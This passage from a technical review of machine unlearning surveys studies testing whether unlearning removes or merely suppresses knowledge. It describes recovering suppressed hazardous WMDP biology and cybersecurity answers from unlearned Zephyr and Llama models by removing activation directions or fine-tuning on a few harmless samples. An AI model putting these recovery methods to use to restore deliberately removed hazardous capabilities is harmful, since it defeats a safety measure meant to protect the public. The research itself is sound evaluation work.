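The researchers looked for answers inside the models using a method called the logit lens. It takes the activation after some layer and applies the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer, which turns the activation into a probability for every token. They took the most probable of the letters A to D as the layer's answer. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, so it cannot learn the answers from labelled examples. But it misses anything that a layer encodes in a different format from the output. In the original Zephyr, it could read correct answers from layer 19 of 32.

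In a second test, the researchers removed certain directions from the activations while the models ran, without changing any weights. The table shows the results on WMDP biology and on MMLU, which they used to check for damage to the models' general abilities.

| | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
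| Answers after removing directions | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| MMLU before removing directions | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| MMLU after removing directions | – | 57.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |

RMU looks the most thorough of the three methods if the logit lens is the only test. Its best layer gives 31.8%, barely more than the model's own answers, while the best layer after refusal training gives 48.2% (the paper's text says 56%). Yet only the RMU model recovers completely once the directions are removed. The difference between 64.7% and 64.4% is about four questions out of 1,273. The pattern is the same in cybersecurity, where the RMU model rises from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

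The recovered answers must come from the unlearned model's own weights, because the edit removes only one direction per layer, the same for every question, and so few directions could not encode the answers to more than a thousand questions. The researchers used the original Zephyr model, which an outsider might not have, to find the directions. Without it, they still raised the RMU model's biology score to 54.6%.

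### An eraser that undoes unlearning

Removing a direction u of length 1 turns an activation h into

h − (h · u)u

This is the basic operation of concept erasure. In the toy memory, it turns v_i + 100u back into v_i. An eraser can also remove the offset that RMU adds, because that offset varies between inputs, being large on hazardous text and small elsewhere. Erasing it lets the later layers calculate more or less as they did before, and the knowledge comes back.

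The logit lens may have failed because the answer was in the activations but too faint to read, as in the toy memory, or because the model never retrieved it. RMU trained layers 5 to 7, and in the original model the answers become readable only at layer 19, so much of the retrieval probably happens in between, in layers whose weights RMU did not change. If the offset disrupts those layers, the activations lack the answer and even a perfect probe on them would fail, although the weights still contain it. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' linear probes, which scored close to chance on RMU models.

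The damage from RMU seems to be concentrated in one place. Removing a direction at a single layer brought the RMU model to 56.7% but the NPO and refusal-trained models to at most 38%, so their suppression is probably spread over more of the network.

The paper interprets NPO's lower recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning. That may be right, but the edit also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so damage from the edit could account for some of the missing biology knowledge. A different choice of directions recovered 49.4%, so 45.1% was not the most that could be recovered from the weights. On cybersecurity, removing directions at every layer reduced the NPO model's WMDP score to 23.4% and its MMLU score to 25.6%, both about chance. A tester who looked only at WMDP would have missed the general damage and concluded that the unlearning had withstood the recovery attempt.

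The researchers acknowledge that they tested RMU under conditions its designers had not assumed. RMU was meant for models that people can use only through an interface, where they cannot edit activations. Direct access is still the right condition for testing whether knowledge has left the weights, and users of open-weight models have that access.

### Silent outputs and readable features

Most evidence for the opposite disagreement, in which probes recover information that the model's outputs don't show, comes from image classifiers. An image classifier computes an activation vector h from a picture, and its final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get one score per class. In class unlearning, a developer tries to make the network forget one class. Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures in each.

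*Erased, but Not Gone* removed the airplane class from ResNet-18, a standard image network, with seven unlearning methods. The experimenters then froze each network and trained a new final layer, or probe, on all ten classes, including airplanes. For four of the methods, the unlearned network recognised at most 0.02% of the airplanes, while the probe recognised between 70.2% and 83.4%. The same kind of probe reached 98.2% on the original network.

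Simple algebra shows how this can happen. If z is a vector for which Wz = 0, then

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

Adding z to the activation therefore changes none of the scores. ResNet-18's final layer turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output. A probe has its own weights, so it can read information along any of these directions.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, traced much of the forgetting to the final layer. In a well-trained classifier, the row of W that scores a class points in nearly the same direction as the average activation for that class. After unlearning, this still held for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's row had turned away from its average. For an idealised network in which the activations do not change, Gao and colleagues worked out where gradient difference sends that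 row. If μ is the average activation of the forgotten class, the row becomes

−(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1

The forgotten class's row now points in exactly the opposite direction from the pictures it used to match. Every other row is closer to them in direction, so if the network picks the class with the closest row, it never picks the forgotten class for those pictures.

Gao and colleagues then applied seven methods to the final layer alone. On CIFAR-10, with one class to forget, every method reduced the network's accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other classes at 93% or more. The original network had scored 94.0% on both. Because the earlier layers were unchanged, the features of the forgotten class were intact, and putting the old final layer back would have restored accuracy on that class. A network can therefore have zero accuracy on the forget set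 even when nothing has been removed from its features.

### Putting the features back

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the class, but not that the rest of the network can still use it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested this by restoring features inside unlearned networks. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to one class in each dataset, birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. Deleting these features from the original network lowered its accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

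After applying 12 unlearning methods, they ran each picture of the forgotten class through both the original and the unlearned network. If a feature had the value f_o in the original network and f_u in the unlearned one, they replaced f_u with

f_u + 10 · (f_o − f_u)

The factor of 10 pushes the value well past the original. On both datasets, eight of the 12 methods reached over 80% accuracy on the forgotten class at at least one of the three layers tested. For example, a method that trains on random labels for the forget set went from 0% to 100% on birds. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it.

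One of the eight methods was retraining on the other nine classes, and its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because the retrained network started from the ImageNet-21K weights and inherited their features. It therefore did not meet the requirement of retrain equivalence that the network be trained from scratch.

The experiment is good evidence that the later layers still respond to bird features. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned network can still recognise a bird, because the restored values come from the original network's processing of the same picture, and that network has already distinguished the bird from a ship. Jang and colleagues also report no results for restoring bird features on pictures of other things, so it is unclear how often such a strong intervention would make the network answer "bird" when there is no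 bird.

A method called EU-K stayed at 0% throughout, and Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. But EU-K resets the network's last layers and retrains them on the retained classes. Perhaps the earlier layers still compute the old features and the new layers don't respond to them.

### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show why a recovery test needs inputs without the target. They used a network small enough to trace every feature. It compresses 16 input features, each present a tenth of the time, into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16. With only four numbers, features have to share directions. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing B but keep reconstructing the rest, while holding the compression step fixed.

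Leaving the other features aside, the score for B is

q(x_B − x_A) + b

where x_A and x_B are the strengths of the two features, and q and b are numbers set by training. The network outputs the score if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose, with made-up values, that q = 0.5 and suppression has lowered b to −1. An input with only B, at strength 0.8, scores −0.6, and an input with only A, at the same strength, scores −1.4. The output is zero for both. Setting b back to 0 changes the scores to 0.4 and −0.4, so the output is positive only when B is present. Someone could also make the output rise by taking the absolute value of the suppressed scores, which gives 0.6 for B and 1.4 for A. But the network would then report B more strongly when B is absent.

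Samanta and colleagues ran both interventions on 100 such networks. They measured how often an input containing B got a higher output than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Suppression left this figure at 0.505. Restoring the single number b raised it to 0.815, while taking absolute values lowered it to 0.159. Both interventions would have looked like recovery in a test that used only inputs containing B. Restoring b was still only partly successful, since the networks then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

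The experimenters also applied LEACE to B in 30 networks of this kind. Erasure and suppression both lowered detection of B to about 0.50, but erasure raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044 because A lies on the same axis as B. Suppression did not change the shared axis, so A's error stayed the same and B remained recoverable.

The result changed when training could also alter the compression step. The length of b's direction then shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring b no longer helped. A linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees could still detect a signal, scoring 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. That signal was fragile, since a little random noise in the activations reduced the second probe's score to 0.502.

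Most of this shrinkage came from training the network on the features it was supposed to keep. When the experimenters trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, B's length fell to 0.0025, but it stayed at 0.2 when they kept B out of the inputs. B is independent of the other features in this network, so its contribution to the four numbers interferes with reconstructing those features without helping to predict them, and training removes this interference. A retain loss may therefore remove information as well as protect it. In a language model, however, the forget topic is usually related to much of what the model should keep, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to language models.

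### Recognising a class the network never saw

A network that never saw a class can still produce a high probe score for it, so a high score alone doesn't prove that an unlearned network has kept the class. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe on a network retrained without airplanes recognised 45.1% of them. Gao and colleagues left out each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and found an average of 77.4% for the retrained networks.

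Gao and colleagues explain this by feature transfer. A network that has learned to tell birds, ships and trucks apart probably already responds to wings, sky and metal surfaces. A probe trained on labelled airplanes can learn which combination of these features means "airplane". Its score therefore partly measures what the probe learned from its own training data.

Neither study explains why their baselines differ so much. The network with the lower baseline started from weights trained on a related dataset, CIFAR-100, which should have helped it. However, its probe trained for only ten passes over the data at a low learning rate, which may have lowered the score. Probe scores are therefore hard to compare across studies, and each study needs its own retrained network as a reference.

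The next table shows probe accuracy on forgotten classes in four of the settings that Gao and colleagues tested. It covers the four unlearning methods that brought the network's own accuracy on those classes below 6% in all four settings. Tiny-ImageNet is an image dataset with 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
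| Original network | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |

When the networks had to forget a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe scored higher on networks retrained without that class than on the original. It scored lower on all four unlearned networks than on the retrained ones, so the unlearned networks' scores of 67% to 79% are no evidence that they retained anything. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison covers only five classes.

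With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the retrained baseline falls to 30.4%, and the unlearned networks score 24 to 27 points higher. That gap is much better evidence of retention than the raw scores. The baseline probably falls because removing many classes also removes related classes from which useful features could transfer. In CIFAR-100, for instance, each set of ten forgotten classes consisted of two whole groups of related classes.

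Reducing the probe's accuracy to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, would require features that are worse for recognising airplanes than those of a network retrained without airplane images. Gao and colleagues developed a method that lowers the probe's accuracy by tying each row of the final layer to the average activation of its class, so that training cannot suppress a class only by rotating its row. Combined with another method, UNSIR, it reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained network, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.0% to 91.8%. The unlearned network itself still recognised 12.9% of images from the forgotten class.

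Gao and colleagues say their approach consistently gives lower probe scores than retraining, but their results include exceptions. When they combined it with random labels on CIFAR-10, the probe scored 85.7%, and the network itself still recognised 80.7% of the forgotten class.

The aim of unlearning determines whether a score below the retrained baseline is desirable. For a privacy request, the goal is to match the retrained network, and features that distinguish one class unusually poorly could reveal what the developer removed. For a dangerous capability, a score below the baseline may be worthwhile, but achieving it could damage features that the model uses to recognise the retained classes.

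Matching the baseline doesn't make a network equivalent to a retrained one either. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, SCRUB's probe score of 46.0% was within a point of the retrained network's. But SCRUB's network scored 0.517 against retrained networks on a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the forget-set pictures, where 1 means identical. The retrained networks averaged 0.800 against one another.

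### From image classes to stored facts

A model can get an image's class from the input, as it can the gender of a biography's subject, but it has to get the founding year of the World Health Organization from its weights. A model retrained without that fact cannot infer it from features learned from other facts, so a probe's accuracy on the retrained model should be close to chance for facts that nobody could guess. If a probe trained on some organisations' founding years predicted those of others well, that would be evidence that the model had kept them.

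Probes for a topic have the same problem as probes for an image class, since they would also succeed on a language model retrained without the topic. WMDP questions probably share this problem in part, because a model can work out some of the answers from general biology it was supposed to keep.

The method for hiding a class in an image network also applies only partly to language models. An image classifier's final layer has one row of weights for airplanes, and a developer can suppress the class by rotating that row. A language model's final layer has a row for each token, not for each subject, and the tokens in an answer about virology also occur in harmless text. Suppressing a subject therefore has to happen at least partly in earlier layers, as it does with RMU.

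When a final layer computes ten scores from a 512-dimensional representation, most directions in that representation have no effect on the scores. A language model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a few thousand numbers, so every direction can affect at least some of them. But if a tester records only the scores for the answers A, B, C and D, most directions again have no effect on the recorded scores.

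According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Lynch and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could extract knowledge from an unlearned language model about as well as from the original. The refusal-trained Zephyr provides cleaner evidence because the logit lens, unlike a probe, isn't trained and so can't learn the answers from training data. The model chose the right answer 27.9% of the time, while the logit lens read the right letter from one of its layers for 48.2% of the same questions.

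## What comes back after fine-tuning

An unlearned model might give 1949 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, then give the correct year, 1948, after further fine-tuning. The correct year may have been in the weights all along. But if the fine-tuning text mentioned it, the model may have relearned it, so the new answer is not evidence about what unlearning had removed.

Earlier relearning tests could not show whether unlearning had removed knowledge or only hidden it. Researchers counted how many training steps, or how many examples from the forget set, a model needed to regain its old accuracy, and took a low count as a sign that the knowledge had only been hidden. Deeb and Roger object that the count has no baseline, since nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost the knowledge would learn it again. A developer can also raise the count with methods that slow fine-tuning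 without removing any knowledge.

### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn 785 independent facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Because the facts are independent, retraining on the first group can't teach the model the second. It can still expose facts that remain hidden in the model, because the model unlearned both groups together, and whatever suppresses one group probably suppresses the other.

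They built four datasets of this kind.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Questions sorted into ten categories that share little information | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions, without those that test a skill or reuse the same information | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for random names | Fine-tuning |

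On MMLU, they retrained the model on four categories, tested it on a fifth and used the other five as the retain set.

The experiment tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and a method that fine-tunes the model on false statements, one for each wrong answer choice in a question. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the forgetting had to carry over to a new format.

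Practice with multiple-choice questions might raise any model's score. The experimenters therefore retrained the original model on the same 628 facts and compared the two:

recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

Here each A is a model's accuracy on the 157 held-out facts after retraining on the other facts. The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method for knowledge from the original training.

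Because some correct answers are lucky guesses, this figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45.4 points out of 55, or 83%. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 31%. The estimates are also rough, since each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. But neither issue comes close to changing the conclusion that most of the information was still in the weights. The result is least informative for training on false statements, which had lowered accuracy less than the other methods.

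The conclusion depends on the 628 facts not helping a model answer questions about the other 157. Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining a model that had never seen the random birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, which is not far above chance, and some of the excess is probably luck because this was the highest score from several attempts. The other datasets can't be tested this way without a version of the model that never learned those facts. On MMLU and WMDP, a model might also learn from the practice questions how to spot likely answers without knowing the facts, which would somewhat inflate the recovery rate.

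Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain loss on the Years dataset to test whether this loss had prevented the unlearning methods from removing more knowledge. Even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to a high level. It often did so even without any retain loss. They also retrained Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

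A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. If a model still contained the facts but stored each in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because it requires that learning one item not help with another. Retraining a model on half of a set of programming exercises will make it better at the other half, whether or not it could program before.

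### Facts that a model learned late

The results for Random Birthdays were different. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on false statements were below 35%. In a related experiment, a model fine-tuned on such birthdays reached 98% accuracy. If the original model here was about as accurate, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to 34% accuracy, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. These two methods may therefore have removed the facts.

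A related experiment by Deeb and Roger makes another explanation less likely, namely that retraining cannot expose hidden facts of this kind. They taught a model random birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, which forced the facts into the first half. They then made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so they knew the facts were still there. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to suppress the answers for some people and not for others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

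Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts and leave the question open.

TOFU's invented authors inspired the birthdays dataset, and models learn both through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger did not test TOFU, and its facts are more varied than a list of birth years. Still, their results suggest that if fine-tuning restores the facts about TOFU's authors after unlearning, the unlearning method is probably also weak on knowledge from the original training. If the facts do not return, the method may have succeeded only because they were easy to remove. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on knowledge from the original training.

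Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) compared their method, BLADE, with earlier ones on TOFU and two other benchmarks. They call it robust because it stays stable when the forget set grows fourfold or when the developer unlearns four times in a row. This stability is useful, but it is different from resistance to relearning. BLADE leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that disabling the adapter leaves the original model intact. Anyone who holds the model and the adapter separately can therefore restore the forgotten facts without fine-tuning.

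### Recovery from ten samples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* addressed the problem of reteaching without building sets of independent facts. It fine-tuned the same three versions of Zephyr as in its other tests, using so little text, or text so far from the test questions, that the text could hardly have taught the answers.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology. The original model scored 64.4%.

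| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

For the RMU model, the retain-set samples were texts from a collection of general biology papers. The collection excluded the papers behind the WMDP questions, and a keyword filter removed related topics. For the other two models, the samples were multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from papers in the same collection.

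Fine-tuning on ten harmless samples, with the relevant topics filtered out, raised the RMU model's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions. Ten short texts cannot contain the answers to 400 questions, so nearly all of the recovered answers must have already been in the weights. The NPO model recovered more from ten harmless samples than from five hazardous ones. The comparison is loose because the number of samples differs, but it fits the idea that the content of the text matters little.

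Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' general ability. Training on ten retain-set samples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, and training on five forget-set samples raised them slightly for all three models.

With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than the result with ten samples, because 1,000 biology texts might teach a model something that helps with the test, and the researchers had no comparison model that lacked the knowledge. Still, it counts against taking NPO's smaller recovery from ten samples as proof that NPO had removed the rest of the knowledge.

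The refusal-trained model, the baseline for suppressing knowledge without removing it, recovered to 57.0%. The RMU model recovered further, so by this measure RMU was less effective than refusal training at keeping the knowledge inaccessible.

### Models that resist because they are broken

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied twelve unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They then put eleven of the resulting models through the same limited amount of relearning.

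If a model regains nothing, unlearning may have removed the knowledge, but it may also have done nothing at all, or ruined the model. TRIAGE is a way of telling these cases apart by measuring how unlearning changed the model's response to different texts. For each weight i and each collection of texts, it computes

F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

where L is the model's loss on a text and θ_i is the weight. F_i is large if a small change to that weight would strongly affect the loss on those texts. If F is the list of these values before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, the relative change is

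100% · ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

Ataee and Triantafillou computed this change for the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia text. A large change on Wikipedia text suggests general damage. The results fall into three groups.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Change on forget set | Change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained on WMDP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.1% or less | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
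| Mainly on the target field | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| General damage | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Six models regained almost nothing after fine-tuning, but unlearning had not succeeded in any of them. ATU, RSV and Obliviate, three recent methods, had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to regain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA had reduced accuracy to chance on the hazardous questions, but also on harmless questions about virology, biology and computer security. Gradient ascent also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text roughly a thousandfold.

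Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all five models that had lost accuracy through unlearning but still worked. The RMU model gained 27.4 points and the Adaptive RMU model 30.2, and other figures from the study suggest that this was nearly everything they had lost. Gradient ascent cut the original accuracy by 55.1% and left the model at chance, or about 25%, so the original model must have scored about 56%. RMU had cut that score by 48.4%, to about 29%, and Adaptive RMU by 53.9%, to about 26%, so the gains bring both back to about 56%. The DPO model gained the least, 5.9 points, but it had lost only about five, so its small gain need not mean that it resisted relearning well.

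Relearning probably brought back answers the RMU model already had rather than teaching it new ones. The three nearly unchanged models still got more than 40% of the hazardous questions wrong, so relearning that taught new answers should have raised their scores, but they gained at most 0.6 points.

The damaged models may not have lost the knowledge for good. Deeb and Roger often recovered unlearned facts from a similar Llama model after unlearning without a retain loss, which for gradient difference amounts to gradient ascent. The gains in TRIAGE may be near zero because the models were too badly damaged for a small amount of fine-tuning to get them working again.

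Ataee and Triantafillou also report that models with a larger change on the forget set tend to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the eleven models). Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, because a model that unlearning has not changed has nothing to regain. They do not present their measure as a test of removal, since a change in F may come from removing knowledge or from suppressing it.

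On TOFU, most unlearning runs barely changed F on the Llama and Zephyr models. Ataee and Triantafillou write that such a result may mean either that removing a few fine-tuned facts requires little change to the weights or that unlearning has failed, and that only the model's behaviour can show which. The first explanation would fit Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuned facts are superficial.

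### Is unrelated text enough?

Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not bring back the knowledge in models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. This seems to contradict the ten-sample result.

Half of these models came from RAd, which adds a fixed concept vector to activations on forget-set text, and half from RAb, which trains the model to remove a concept direction from those activations. The next table shows how fine-tuning on five forget-set samples from one of the two fields affected four RAd versions of Zephyr. The original Zephyr scored 63.9% in biology and 43.3% in cybersecurity.

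| Vector used in unlearning | Biology before | Biology after biology text | Biology after cybersecurity text | Cybersecurity before | Cybersecurity after cybersecurity text | Cybersecurity after biology text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 25.3% | 42.3% | 33.6% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
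| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 27.5% | 26.5% |

With the random vector, five samples about cybersecurity restored almost as much biology knowledge as five samples about biology. Computer code doesn't teach virology, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning recovered knowledge the model still had. Biology text also restored some cybersecurity knowledge, though less than half of what the model had lost.

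The effect was just as strong with RAb. One RAb model had unlearned with the truthfulness direction, and its biology score rose from 39.8% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples. But RAb had suppressed the knowledge less thoroughly before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on five samples restored little biology knowledge in the RAd models trained with truthfulness or sentiment vectors, but the knowledge was still there. When Dang and colleagues removed certain directions from the activations, the two models scored 62.8% and 63.8%, almost as high as the original. In the truthfulness model, fine-tuning on the five biology samples also lowered MMLU from 54.9% to 47.4%, so general damage may have masked part of the recovery. Fine-tuning on more samples from the forget set or the same field did restore the knowledge.

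In Dang and colleagues' study, only Wikipedia text failed to restore the knowledge, whereas *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports recovery from ten unrelated samples. Both studies used Zephyr, although they unlearned with different methods. Both fine-tuned on between 5 and 1,000 samples for three epochs, so the length of training does not explain the difference. The results differ because the studies classify text differently. The ten samples that restored the RMU model came from WMDP's collection of general biology papers, which *An Adversarial Perspective* calls unrelated because it does not cover the test questions. Dang and colleagues used the same collection but call it relevant because it is about biology, and they reserve "irrelevant" for Wikipedia text.

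The two findings are compatible. Text can restore knowledge without containing any of it, but probably only if it triggers the suppression that unlearning put in place. Developers of RMU and RAd models typically use Wikipedia text as the retain set, so unlearning has already trained the model to process such text normally, and further training on it should change little. By contrast, RMU disrupts much of biology along with the hazardous part, so a model can only get better at predicting general biology papers by undoing some of that disruption. This also explains why cybersecurity text could restore biology knowledge, since Dang and colleagues had unlearned the two fields together and pushed both in the same direction.

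This explanation does not cover the NPO and refusal-trained models. Their retain data during unlearning included questions from the same collection as the ten samples that later restored them, so they had already been trained on that kind of text. Perhaps those samples worked because they had the same format as the test. After training on ten biology questions that involve picking an option, a model may be more likely to pick one in the next.

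A biologist who fine-tunes a published RMU model on harmless papers to make it more useful in the laboratory could unintentionally restore the hazardous knowledge.

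## Why forgotten knowledge returns quickly, and what slows it

Ten harmless biology texts can restore hundreds of forgotten answers, even though none of the texts contains those answers. How this happens is hard to see in a language model because nobody can identify which weights store an answer. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies networks small enough that a person can read the stored knowledge from the weights.

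### Erased clauses in a two-layer network

Each network learns a logical formula made of clauses, such as "A, B, C and D are all true". It receives a true or false value for each variable and should output "yes" if the values satisfy at least one clause. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a clause, while others suppress incorrect "yes" outputs. Each clause is therefore a piece of knowledge that an experimenter can locate in the network and try to erase while keeping the rest.

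The study compared gradient ascent with two other ways of erasing a clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to copy the original's outputs on data without the clause. The experimenters chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the erased clause but preserved its detection of the others. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes over the data) and recorded when it again detected 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause.

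The table gives the median number of epochs for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Erasure method | Fine-tuning on the erased clause | Fine-tuning on all clauses | Fine-tuning on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of networks never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

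Fine-tuning on the other clauses often restored a forgotten clause, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include it. Recovery was faster when clauses shared variables. In those cases, all the task-vector networks recovered, taking a median of 6 epochs, and only 17% of the gradient-ascent networks failed to recover.

Gradient ascent and the task vector had left the clause's weights pointing in almost exactly their original direction. Random drift might therefore be enough to undo such a slight change. To find out whether fine-tuning drifts or retraces the erasure, Kodama and colleagues took each neuron's weights for one clause and compared two vectors. Let d₀ be the change that would restore the original weights, and d_f the change that fine-tuning made. Then

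parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f along d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

Suppose erasure lowered all four weights of a clause by 0.2, so that d₀ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). If fine-tuning raises them by 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.06, the parallel fraction is 0.98. If it raises only one of them, the fraction is 0.5. Changes in random directions would give an average fraction of about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight variables, the largest clauses in the study.

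After task-vector erasure, the average parallel fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every type of neuron, clause and fine-tuning data. After gradient ascent, it fell as low as 0.71, but it was still 0.98 or 0.99 for erased clauses with fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. These values are strong evidence against random drift.

They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning acts specifically on the erased clause. The measure ignores sign, so a step further away from the original weights scores as high as a step back toward them. All the variables in a clause also play the same role, so almost any training signal about the clause will probably move its weights together, along the line that erasure used. The fraction was high even for clauses that had not been erased. The recovery times show that the weights moved in the right direction, and the faster recovery with shared variables suggests that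 weights used by several clauses are part of the link.

Distillation gave the most lasting result. The new network's clause weights bore no relation to the original ones, so fine-tuning had no erasure to reverse. Even when clauses shared variables, fine-tuning on the other clauses restored the erased one in only 6% of the networks. This is removal in a strict sense, and it is consistent with how slowly the language model that Lee and colleagues distilled into random weights relearned Korean. But the distilled network also failed to learn the clause within 60 epochs from data that included it, unless the data contained nothing else. Such resistance would be useful when the removed skill is hazardous, but it would be a problem if the developer later wanted to add the skill.

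### Directions that many texts share

In the toy memory, fine-tuning on n facts left only c/(n + 1) of the offset on the other facts, because all the facts shared that offset. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran the model on forget-set text and computed the principal components of its activations, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The first few, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the many others are called minor components.

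They then unlearned the text, fine-tuned the model, and measured how much of the change along each component v_k fine-tuning had undone:

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) · v_k / (h_u − h_o) · v_k

Here h_o is the original activation, h_u is the activation after unlearning, and h_r is the activation after fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 means complete reversal. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed a much smaller share of the small change along minor components.

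A simplified model of training gives a formula for the difference:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T)

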